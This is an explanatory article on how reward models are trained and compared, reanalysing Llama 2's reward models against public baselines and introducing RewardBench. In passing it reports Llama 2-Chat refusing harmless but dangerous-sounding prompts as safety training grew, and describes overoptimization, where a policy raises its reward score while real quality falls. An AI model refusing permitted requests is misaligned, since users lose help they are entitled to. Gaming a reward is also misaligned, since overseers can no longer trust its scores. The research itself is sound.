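# Comparing reward models with public baselines on helpfulness and safety

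## How reward models are trained, used and scored

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a judgment of how good the answer is, usually a single number. Chatbot developers use it in place of human raters, who could never read every answer a language model writes during training. Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human choices between answers and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher.

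Since the policy learns whatever earns a high score, developers want to know how good the reward model is before using computing power to train the policy with it. They commonly compare it with public baselines, which are reward models or general chat models that anyone can download or query. They run all the models on the same set of human choices between answers and count how often each model gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. Many developers report separate figures for helpfulness and safety.

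### Preference pairs and the HH-RLHF data

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic gathered the first widely used public collection of these pairs to cover both helpfulness and safety. Researchers call the collection HH-RLHF, for "helpful and harmless". Crowdworkers chatted with a language model through a web page that showed two candidate replies at every turn. On the helpfulness task, they asked for help with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest reply. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and picked the more harmful reply. The reply they did not pick is therefore the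 "chosen" one for training a harmless assistant.

The paper's batches total about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not screen them for agreement with anyone else. The web page also recorded how strongly a worker preferred one reply. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight. Lambert describes this reduction to a binary choice as the usual practice. A "chosen" label means only that the worker preferred that reply to the other one, so both replies may be wrong, or both may be fine.

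### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the human choices in the data as probable as possible. For each pair, this means lowering the loss

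loss = −log P(chosen over rejected),

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the formula gives a probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. With the two scores swapped, the probability of the human choice falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70, so the pair pulls much harder on the parameters. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

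The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. For the same reason, a raw score of 7 from one reward model and 3 from another don't show which model is better. The gaps are meaningful if the training has worked. When Bai and colleagues compared predicted with actual choices, a model trained only on helpfulness data matched the formula very well, while one trained on a mixture of helpful and harmless data was slightly under-confident.

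The comparisons include three kinds of reward model. A scalar reward model is a language model whose last layer, which normally predicts the next word, is replaced by a small layer that outputs one number. It takes the prompt and one answer together as input and scores each answer separately.

A generative reward model, or LLM judge, is a language model that writes its verdict as text. The developer gives it a prompt, typically along with two answers and instructions for judging them, and it produces a short explanation followed by a choice. This needs no special training, so any general chat model can serve as a baseline. It also introduces new sources of error, such as a tendency to favour the first answer.

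The third kind is a by-product of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Let p be the probability that the trained policy gives to an answer, and p₀ the probability that the same answer had under the reference model, normally the policy before this training. The implicit reward is

s = β log(p / p₀) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

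where β is a positive constant that the developer sets. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt the last term cancels, and β does not affect which answer comes out ahead. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the paper that introduced the RewardBench test, score DPO models in exactly this way. If training has tripled the probability of answer A and raised that of answer B by only a fifth, A wins, even if B is still the likelier answer of the two. The method fails where the developer has not released the reference model.

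### What developers do with the scores

Best-of-N is the simplest use of a reward model. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. Bai and colleagues used this method to collect part of HH-RLHF, mostly with N = 16. Rejection sampling, a related method, also trains the policy on the highest-scoring answers.

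Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it puts the reward model inside the training loop. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This happens many thousands of times. The quantity that PPO raises is usually the score minus a penalty:

total reward = s − η × KL.

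The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the model it started as, and η sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers and keeps it near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. If the penalty is too weak, the score can keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

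DPO skips the loop and trains the policy directly on a fixed set of pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss with the implicit reward in place of s. A separate reward model can still label the pairs, and some DPO variants use one to label new answers during training.

Best-of-N requires a reward model to find the best of many answers from one policy, while PPO requires the model's scores to stay sensible as the policy changes. A test on fixed pairs measures neither ability directly. Bai and colleagues noticed part of this difficulty early, when they found that their reward models became less accurate if both replies in a pair already had high scores. Such pairs become more common as a policy improves.

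### Accuracy and its margin of error

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. Some newer tests offer one good answer and three bad ones, and count a success only if the good answer gets the highest score. Guessing then gives 25%, so the two kinds of scores are not directly comparable. A reward model that beats each bad answer 80% of the time would succeed on only 51% of such sets if the three comparisons were independent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In practice it would do somewhat better, because all three comparisons involve the same good answer.

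A test set is a sample of the pairs its builders might have collected, and another sample would have given a slightly different accuracy. Miller (2024) describes the standard way to estimate this uncertainty in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For an accuracy p on n independent pairs, the standard error is sqrt(p(1−p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points and the interval runs from 62% to 68%.

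The usual standard error assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs in HH-RLHF are not fully independent. One conversation typically yields about four comparisons, and a reward model may get several of them wrong for the same reason. Miller recommends a corrected standard error for grouped questions. On one reading-comprehension test, the correction tripled the standard error.

Suppose a second reward model scores 62% on the same 1,000 pairs. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so a 3-point lead could be luck. But both models were scored on the same pairs, and many of those pairs are probably easy for both or hard for both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to two students who sit the same exam, where a gap in marks is more informative than it would be if they had sat different exams.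 A paired test therefore uses only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the first model alone is right on 80 pairs and the second alone on 50, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points and the lead is unlikely to be chance. If the counts are 180 and 150, the lead is still 3 points, but the standard error is 1.8 points and the result is inconclusive.

Published tables rarely include these counts. Wang offers a rule of thumb for such cases, which is that the paired standard error of a difference is often about the same as the standard error of one model's score. On 1,000 pairs, that would make leads of less than about 3 points doubtful. Wang derived the rule by comparing many language models on standard tests, mainly in areas such as coding and mathematics, so it is at best a guide for reward models. LLM judges add some noise because the same judge may give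 a different verdict when it runs again. Averaging over several runs reduces this noise.

### Why helpfulness and safety need separate tests

In one HH-RLHF example that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the user asks for a well-known singer's home address. The chosen reply is a refusal, and the rejected reply gives an address. Someone who judged only whether the reply did what the user asked would reverse the label. A reward model trained on that person's choices would consistently prefer replies that comply with harmful requests.

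A reward model can score below 50% on helpfulness or safety. Bai and colleagues found that models trained mainly on one did "much worse than chance" on the other. Favoring needless refusals lowers a model's helpfulness score just as much as favoring harmful answers lowers its safety score. Averaging the two scores would hide both failures. A model with 75% on helpfulness and 35% on safety has the same mean as one with 55% on each, though the first usually prefers the less safe response and the second has learned very little.

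A single model can be trained for both helpfulness and safety, despite the conflict between them. Bai and colleagues got good results from training on a mixture of the two kinds of data, and larger models handled the mixture better. Developers still have to decide which quality takes priority when they can't have both. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers write that they prioritized helpfulness during training and left the harder design decisions for later.

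### The ceiling that disagreement sets

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, which limits how accurate any reward model can be. If 70 out of 100 annotators would pick answer A, and the test set records only one annotator's choice, a model does best by scoring A higher, which will match the label 70% of the time. Lambert and colleagues put this limit at 60 to 70% for older test sets, including HH-RLHF.

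They take that range from Wang and colleagues, whose figures are rates of agreement between people. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The rate at which two people agree is usually somewhat lower than the highest accuracy a model can reach. In the example above, two annotators drawn at random would agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), yet a model can reach 70%. An agreement rate of 63% implies a ceiling of about 75% if every pair is equally contested, and of 63% if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. Real data will lie somewhere between, and the calculation treats researchers and crowdworkers as one pool, which may be wrong. The range of 60 to 70% is therefore a rough guide, but a model that scores in the low seventies on such a set may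 have little room to improve.

Some labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, but some of the disagreement comes from pairs whose replies are almost equally good. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged the gaps between their scores for the chosen and rejected replies. In one pair, a user wanted a running routine, and one reply asked what kind of running interested them while the other asked what kind of program they wanted. The average gap was 0.0027, compared with 9.16 for the pair about the singer's address. Wang and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 relabel a held-out set. It agreed with the original labels on about 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the chosen reply, and on 54% of pairs with gaps near zero.

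Close calls do not explain all disagreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five annotators judged each pair. Annotators diverged on 24% of the pairs, even after the researchers had set aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

Noise in the labels also narrows the gaps between models. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a reward model that is right 90% of the time will score 70%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 65%. The true 10-point lead shrinks to 5, so the test needs about four times as many pairs to detect it. Random noise still leaves the better model ahead on average, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give reason to doubt that the noise is random. In two RLHF datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistency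 was skewed in particular directions, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. With such noise, which of two reward models scores higher on a safety test can depend on which annotators the test's builders kept.

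## Llama 2's reward models against three public baselines

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models, along with chat versions trained with RLHF. The paper *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the reward models used in this training and compares them with three public baselines on six test sets. Meta's own annotators supplied two of the sets, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The paper gives enough detail to recompute several of the figures and test the claims based on them.

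### How Meta collected its pairs

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, picked one of two answers from different versions of the chat model, and graded their preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". For helpfulness, they judged how well an answer met the request. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers and picked the safer answer under Meta's guidelines. Unlike Anthropic, which dropped the weakest preferences from HH-RLHF, Meta kept near-ties, so its test sets contain more pairs on which any reward model will do badly.

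Meta collected about 1.4 million pairs in 14 batches, roughly one a week. It held out 1,000 pairs per batch for testing and pooled them into two test sets, Meta Helpfulness and Meta Safety. The first batch had 5,561 pairs and the last had 249,356, so the early batches make up a far larger share of the test data than of the data as a whole. The last two batches supplied about a third of all pairs but only a seventh of the held-out ones. Since the chat model improved from batch to batch, a typical test pair comes from a weaker model than the one Meta was training at the end.

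Annotators also labelled each answer in the safety data as safe or unsafe. Only the chosen answer was safe in 18% of the pairs, both answers were safe in 47%, and neither was safe in 35%. Meta left out pairs with an unsafe chosen answer and a safe rejected one because it believed people would prefer the safer answer. A safety model would have scored the rejected answer higher in most of those pairs, so leaving them out probably raises its accuracy a little.

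### Why Meta trained two reward models

Bai and colleagues had already shown that one reward model can learn both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that larger models do so better. When they raised the weight of the harmlessness data tenfold, a model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while one with 52 billion lost 1.5%. Meta nevertheless trained separate Helpfulness and Safety models. Touvron and colleagues reason that separate models have an easier task, because a single model would have to both pick the better answer and tell hostile prompts from innocent ones. They also found safe answers that scored high on safety and low on helpfulness, and unsafe answers with the reverse pattern, which confirms that the two qualities conflict. But they give no results for a single model trained for both, so readers cannot tell how much using two models helped.

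Meta trained both reward models on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. The Helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness pairs, plus equal parts of its safety pairs and public preference data. The Safety model used Meta's safety pairs and Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, with helpfulness data making up 10% of the mix. This 10% helped most on pairs where both answers were safe.

Meta also changed the Bradley-Terry loss to make use of the annotators' grades. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the new loss is

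loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected) − m),

where the margin m grows with the strength of the preference. Meta tried a large margin (3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades) and a small one (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0). Take a pair graded "significantly better" on which the chosen answer leads by 1.5. Without a margin the loss is 0.20, and training has little left to correct. With m = 3 the loss is 1.70, and the lead must grow to 4.5 before the loss falls back to 0.20.

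Adding a margin raised the Helpfulness model's accuracy on Meta Helpfulness only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. The large margin raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but accuracy on near-ties fell slightly. By Wang's rule of thumb, any difference below about 0.8 points would be doubtful even if the test set held 14,000 pairs. The margin had a more visible effect on the scores, which moved towards the extremes and split into two clusters. Touvron and colleagues warn that PPO can be sensitive to such a shift, which pairwise accuracy does not measure.

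A second change, made only to the Safety model, better illustrates what pairwise accuracy can miss. Meta added a loss term that trained the model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Accuracy on Meta Safety rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe answers that the model scored below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

### How Meta combined the two scores

For most of the project Meta used rejection sampling, and it added PPO only at the end. PPO needs one reward for each answer, so Meta had to merge the two scores. Both lie between 0 and 1 after a pass through σ, and the rule is:

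- use the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke unsafe answers, or if the safety score is below 0.15;
- otherwise use the helpfulness score.

Suppose the policy answers an ordinary, untagged question and the Helpfulness model scores the answer 0.90. The reward is 0.90 if the Safety model scores the answer 0.20, but 0.10 if the Safety model scores it 0.10. Meta then inverts σ, rescales the result so that rewards have a standard spread, and subtracts the KL penalty.

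This rule depends on a single safety score, whereas pairwise accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher. A model could rank every pair correctly and still score unsafe answers above 0.15, so Meta checked the threshold separately. On Meta Safety, 89% of the answers below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored below the threshold. Many unsafe answers to untagged prompts would therefore have received their helpfulness score.

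The 89% would also be lower in ordinary use. Going by the safety labels, about 44% of the answers in Meta's safety data are unsafe. Together with the two figures above, this implies that about 5% of safe answers fall below the threshold. If only one answer in twenty were unsafe and these rates stayed the same, about two thirds of the answers below 0.15 would be safe. Safe answers to innocent questions probably score higher than safe answers to hostile ones, so the true share may be smaller.

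### The three baselines and the results

The first baseline, SteamSHP-XL, is a reward model with 3 billion parameters from Stanford University. According to Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-XL*, it was trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which records the comments Reddit users collectively preferred in 18 communities, and on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. The second baseline has a few hundred million parameters and comes from Open Assistant, a volunteer project to build a free chatbot. The third is GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest chat model at the time, which Meta used as an LLM judge.

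The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent. Meta used its own two test sets, the two halves of HH-RLHF, OpenAI's set of choices between summaries, and SHP. A dagger marks test sets from a collection that the model's developers are known to have used for training. The last column, which Touvron and colleagues do not give, is the plain mean of the six results.

| Model | Meta Helpfulness | Meta Safety | Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Harmless | OpenAI Summaries | Stanford SHP | Published average | Plain mean |
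|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8 | 43.8 | 66.8† | 34.2 | 54.7 | 75.7† | 55.3 | 54.7 |
| Open Assistant | 53.8 | 53.4 | 67.7† | 68.4† | 71.7† | 55.0 | 63.0 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4 | 58.6 | 58.1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Safety model | 56.2† | 64.5† | 55.4† | 74.7† | 71.7† | 65.2† | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Helpfulness model | 63.2† | 62.8† | 72.0† | 71.0† | 75.5† | 80.0† | 70.6 | 70.8 |

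Touvron and colleagues conclude that their reward models outperform all the baselines overall. The Helpfulness model does so in every column, leading the best baseline by 2.6 to 4.7 points. The Safety model leads the baselines only on the two safety sets, by a little over 6 points on each. On Anthropic Helpful, it is 12 points behind Open Assistant and barely above chance. It also trails SteamSHP-XL on SHP and GPT-4 on Meta Helpfulness, and it ties with Open Assistant on summaries.

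The published averages do not match the plain means of the columns. The differences are small for Meta's models but reach 1.3 points for Open Assistant, so the Safety model's lead over Open Assistant is 2.9 points by the plain mean and 1.3 by the published average. Touvron and colleagues do not explain how they averaged. Unequal weights for the six test sets could produce their figures, as could a seventh test set, missing from the table, on which the four models scored about 59, 71, 62 and 70%. The models rank in the same order by either average.

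GPT-4 has results only on Meta's two test sets, out of six, and therefore no average. Touvron and colleagues remark that it did better than the other outside models without any training for the task, which is true on those two sets and unknown on the other four. The test was also weak. The prompt asked GPT-4 to "Choose the best answer between A and B" without mentioning helpfulness, safety or the guidelines that Meta's annotators followed. On a safety pair, "best" could reasonably mean the more useful answer. Touvron and colleagues describe swapping the order of the answers when GPT-4 judged their chat model against others, but do not mention doing so here. The 58% is best read as a lower bound on what GPT-4 could have done with better instructions. Developers now also train LLM judges specifically for this work.

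### Why SteamSHP-XL falls below chance on safety

On Anthropic Harmless, SteamSHP-XL scored 34.2%, so it rated the more harmful reply higher in about two thirds of the pairs. A broken or badly trained model would have scored close to 50%. SteamSHP-XL had learned only which answers people find more helpful, so it tended to give higher scores to replies that comply with harmful requests, as did the helpfulness-only models of Bai and colleagues. Stanford NLP says that the model predicts which answer people find more helpful, and warns users not to use it to detect toxicity or make ethical judgments.

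The score on Meta Safety, 43.8%, is less extreme because most pairs in that test set do not contain one safe and one unsafe answer. Only 18% do, if the test pairs resemble the safety data as a whole. If SteamSHP-XL was right on half of the other 82%, it must have picked the safe answer in only about 16% of the safe-unsafe pairs to score 43.8% overall. The true figure could be higher, since the model may also have picked the worse of two unsafe answers more than half the time.

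Lambert and colleagues later tested the same model on different pairs in *RewardBench* (2024) and got 85.5% for ordinary chat and 29.0% for safety, so the failure is not limited to Anthropic's or Meta's data. The 34.2% is a reason not to use SteamSHP-XL alone where users may make harmful requests. It is weak evidence of how good Meta's Safety model is, because a 40-point lead is easy to get over a model that was never meant for the task. The more relevant comparison on that test set is with Open Assistant, which scored 68.4%.

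A reward model that favours any refusal could score well on Anthropic Harmless without being a good judge of safety. The audit *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) questions how much HH-RLHF makes models more helpful or more harmless, and cites evidence that models trained on it learn the trade-off between the two, with safer models less likely to answer.

### The advantage of testing on one's own data

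The daggers in the table explain most of the differences between columns. SteamSHP-XL averages 71% on its two daggered test sets and 46% on the other four. Open Assistant averages 69% on its three and 54% on the other three. Both baselines appear competent on data like their own but score near chance on other data, including the two Meta test sets.

Two versions of the Open Assistant model offer close to a controlled comparison, since both start from the same language model, DeBERTa-v3-large. According to OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, the first version was trained on summaries, answers to questions researched on the web, and synthetic pairs. OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023) adds HH-RLHF to these. OpenAssistant reports that accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs rose from 55.62% for the first version to 69.25% for the second, while accuracy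 on summaries slipped from 72.23% to 71.47%. Other training details may have changed as well, but a gain of nearly 14 points on HH-RLHF and none on summaries suggests that the added data caused the improvement. Touvron and colleagues do not specify which version they used, but their results of 67.7 and 68.4% on HH-RLHF fit only the second.

Meta's models have this advantage in all six columns because Meta included the public datasets in its training mix. The models had learned from other pairs by the same annotators, under the same instructions, with answers from the same language models, though this does not mean they had seen the test pairs. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge the advantage for their own two test sets, where they say they expected their models to do best. They had good reason to use those test sets, since the reward models were meant to judge Llama 2-Chat's answers under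 Meta's guidelines.

The comparison on Meta's test sets shows that Meta was right to train its own reward models rather than download one, since the alternatives were barely better than guessing on the answers it needed to judge. A developer with a different chat model and different guidelines would learn very little from this comparison about which reward model to choose.

The comparison is fairer in the columns where the baseline had trained on the same collection. The Helpfulness model leads in these by 2.6 to 4.3 points: 72.0% against 67.7% on Anthropic Helpful, 71.0% against 68.4% on Anthropic Harmless, 75.5% against 71.7% on summaries, and 80.0% against 75.7% on SHP. Size could account for some of this lead. Meta started its reward models from its chat models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more accurate for the same amount of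 data. But the effect may be modest, since Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, with a quarter of the parameters of SteamSHP-XL, averages 72.0% on Stanford NLP's test data, against 72.8% for the larger model.

The comparison may also have been unfair to SteamSHP-XL. Its makers report 73.1% accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, but Meta measured 66.8%. The model accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input, and its makers tested it only on pairs they could cut down to 500. An average example in Meta's data has about 800 tokens by Meta's count, even with only one answer, so much of the conversation would not have fitted. Touvron and colleagues do not describe how they shortened the text. They also seem to have scored each answer separately, although the model normally reads both together, but its makers found that this lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points on average. If the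 makers' 73.1% is the better estimate, the Helpfulness model's lead on Anthropic Helpful disappears. However, the two figures may come from different test pairs, so they do not show which model is better.

### Is the Safety model better at safety?

The Safety model scored 64.5% on Meta Safety and the Helpfulness model 62.8%. This 1.7-point lead could be luck, depending on the number of pairs in the test set, which Touvron and colleagues do not give. They held out 1,000 examples from each of 14 batches. If that means 1,000 safety pairs per batch, Meta Safety has 14,000 pairs. If the 1,000 included both helpfulness and safety pairs, most of them would have concerned helpfulness. In another experiment Meta used about nine times as much helpfulness data as safety data, and a split in that proportion would leave Meta Safety with about 1,400 pairs.

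The standard error of each score is 0.4 points with 14,000 pairs and 1.3 points with 1,400. By Wang's rule of thumb, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same size, so the lead is about four standard errors with 14,000 pairs and well within chance with 1,400. The lead becomes distinguishable from chance at about 3,000 pairs, or about 6,000 if the results are treated as separate samples. More pairs would be needed if several came from the same conversation.

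Other results suggest that the lead is real but small. The Safety model beat the Helpfulness model at all four grades of preference, and by 3.7 points on Anthropic Harmless. The lead on Anthropic Harmless may come partly from training data, because Meta trained the Safety model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness training pairs but the Helpfulness model on only a sample of the public data.

On Meta Helpfulness, the Helpfulness model leads the Safety model by 7.0 points, but on Meta Safety, the Safety model leads by only 1.7. The Helpfulness model, trained on a broad mixture, was thus almost as good at judging safety pairs, which fits what Bai and colleagues found for large models. The threshold rule is a stronger reason than this table for training a separate Safety model, because the rule needs a safety score that means the same thing across prompts.

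### How easy and close pairs move an average

Touvron and colleagues also break down the results on Meta's two test sets by the annotators' grade:

| Model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, Meta Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Helpfulness model, Meta Safety | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
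| Safety model, Meta Helpfulness | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Helpfulness model, Meta Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |

The Safety model is right on 94.3% of the clearest safety pairs and 55.3% of the near-ties. Its overall score is an average of the four figures, weighted by how many pairs fall under each grade. Imagine a test set with 10% of its pairs in the clearest grade, then 20%, 30% and 40% in the others. The Safety model would score

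0.10 × 94.3 + 0.20 × 76.3 + 0.30 × 65.7 + 0.40 × 55.3 = 66.5%.

With the shares reversed, so that 40% of the pairs are clear and 10% are near-ties, the same Safety model would score 79.3% instead of 66.5%. This difference of almost 13 points, which comes only from the mix of pairs, is larger than the Helpfulness model's lead over the best baseline in any column. The Helpfulness model would score 76.1% on the easier set, well above the Safety model's score on the harder one, even though it is less accurate than the Safety model at every grade.

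The gap between two reward models on the same test also shrinks as the share of near-ties grows. The Safety model leads the Helpfulness model by 4.4 points on the clearest safety pairs and by 0.8 on near-ties. Its lead would be 1.9 points on the harder imaginary test set and 3.2 on the easier one.

Touvron and colleagues do not report what share of the Meta Safety pairs is in each of the four grades. No more than 24% could be in the clearest grade, even if all the other pairs were near-ties, because a larger share would push the Safety model's average above 64.5%. With equal shares, the average would have been 72.9%.

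The second breakdown, by safety label, is more useful for judging what the 64.5% measures. When one answer was safe and the other unsafe, the Safety model picked the safe one 94.3% of the time (the same figure as for the clearest grade, though the pairs may differ). It was right on 56.9% of pairs with two safe answers and 59.9% of pairs with two unsafe ones. Weighting these figures by the shares in the safety data gives 64.7%, close to the published score. So the Safety model is very good at telling safe answers from unsafe ones, and its average is low because both answers have the same label in four fifths of the test. If half the pairs had contained one safe and one unsafe answer, it would have scored about 76%.

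The Safety model's 74.7% on Anthropic Harmless and 64.5% on Meta Safety do not show that it judges Anthropic's data better, because Anthropic had removed the weakest preferences and Meta had not. Comparisons over time have the same problem. As Llama 2-Chat improved, annotators saw more pairs of responses that were similar in quality, and the share of near-ties rose steeply from batch to batch. Bai and colleagues measured the effect with a single reward model, which scored 74% on pairs from their earliest chat model, 70% on pairs chosen by best-of-N, and 67% on pairs from models trained with RLHF.

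Touvron and colleagues argue that people agree with one another less on close pairs, so 55% accuracy on near-ties may not be far from the best achievable. They also argue that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for improving the chat model. This is plausible early in training, when the policy still writes many bad answers. Late in training, most candidate answers are decent, so the reward model mostly compares close pairs, where it is right only slightly more often than chance.

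### From a better reward model to a better chat model

Touvron and colleagues call reward-model accuracy one of the most important proxies for the final quality of Llama 2-Chat. They say that, everything else being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the chat model. They argue that ranking two answers is an unambiguous task, whereas there is no agreed way to evaluate a chat model as a whole.

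Meta did not separately test whether a more accurate reward model produces a better chat model. That would have required training several chat models in the same way, with reward models of different accuracy. Instead, each new version of the chat model came with new preference data, a new reward model and new prompts, so any improvement could have come from any of these. The following year, Lambert and colleagues still listed the link between benchmark results and training as an open question in *RewardBench*. Researchers have since tested it more directly with Preference Proxy Evaluations and RewardBench 2.

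Meta checked its reward models against human ratings by having three annotators rate the quality of answers to a separate set of helpfulness and safety prompts on a seven-point scale. The average reward score rose with the human rating, and Touvron and colleagues conclude that the scores are well calibrated and can measure the quality of single answers, even though the models were trained only on pairs. This evidence is useful because PPO and the 0.15 threshold both depend on single scores. However, Touvron and colleagues publish only averages with a band of one standard deviation, not a correlation, and the average can rise even if many individual answers are in the wrong order. The check also cannot rule out overoptimization, which concerns the answers a policy finds after long training against the same reward model.

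Touvron and colleagues watched for that risk with a second reward model, trained on public data, and saw no divergence between it and their own. They also compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT using different judges. Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat higher on both helpfulness and safety from its third RLHF version on. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was smaller, but the final version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human annotators, who judged a different and larger set of helpfulness prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat in 36% of cases and called 31.5% ties, which is a win rate of about 53% with ties excluded. The three results come from different prompts and are only roughly comparable, but they get less favourable to Llama 2-Chat as the judge gets less similar to the reward models used to train it.

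Llama 2's third RLHF version is also some evidence against the idea that reward model accuracy translates directly into chat model quality. It was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, although the models had been improving overall. Meta had trained it only on the best answers from the version before it, and the problem went away when Meta brought back good answers from all earlier versions. The loss came from how Meta used the reward model's scores, and no one has reported that the reward model itself had become worse at judging poems.

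Meta trained six versions of the chat model with increasing amounts of safety data and scored their answers with both reward models. The average safety score improved and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but Meta's researchers noticed while chatting with the models that more safety training made some answers overcautious. They then tested 210 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet, and found that the chat model refused more of them as safety data increased. Needless refusals were rare on ordinary helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05%, so they barely affected the average helpfulness score.

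## RewardBench and its separate scores for chat and safety

Nobody outside Meta could repeat the Llama 2 comparison, because Meta released neither its two test sets nor its reward models. In March 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released a public alternative called RewardBench. It consists of 2,985 preference pairs, code for running a reward model on them, and a leaderboard open to submissions. Ai2 had tested over 30 models when it announced RewardBench, and Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 for their paper on the benchmark. By 16 November 2024 the leaderboard ranked 155, according to *MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024).

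Shared code matters because two teams can get very different results from the same model. Meta reported 68.4% on Anthropic Harmless for its Open Assistant baseline, while Lambert and colleagues list 56.4% for what seems to be the same version. The teams may have used different pairs or shortened long conversations differently. On RewardBench, Meta's two small baselines, Open Assistant and SteamSHP-XL, scored 54.3 and 49.4 overall. The best model in the paper reached 89.0, so by mid-2024 beating either baseline was very weak evidence that a reward model was good.

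### Four sections and how Ai2 built the pairs

| Section | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | comes from a strong chat model or has a high rating | comes from a weaker model or has a low rating |
| Chat Hard | 456 | follows the instruction | is slightly worse, or answers a different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one | answers the harmful request or refuses the harmless one |
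| Reasoning | 1,431 | gives correct code or mathematics | contains a bug or an error |

Few of the labels come from human votes. For the easiest Chat pairs, Ai2 took the chosen answers from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Other pairs combine answers that GPT-4 had rated far apart, such as 10 and 1 out of 10. Ai2's researchers then checked pairs by hand and dropped those where, for example, both answers were wrong. Lambert and colleagues expect a good reward model to pick the chosen answer every time, since it should be better for a reason that can be checked, so the 60 to 70% ceiling they give for older test sets should not apply.

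Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a collection of pairs written to fool LLM judges. In its largest subset, the rejected answer responds well to a closely related instruction instead of the one in the prompt. Starling-RM-34B, the top model at launch, ranked only 31.3% of these pairs correctly, and Open Assistant ranked 5.2% correctly.

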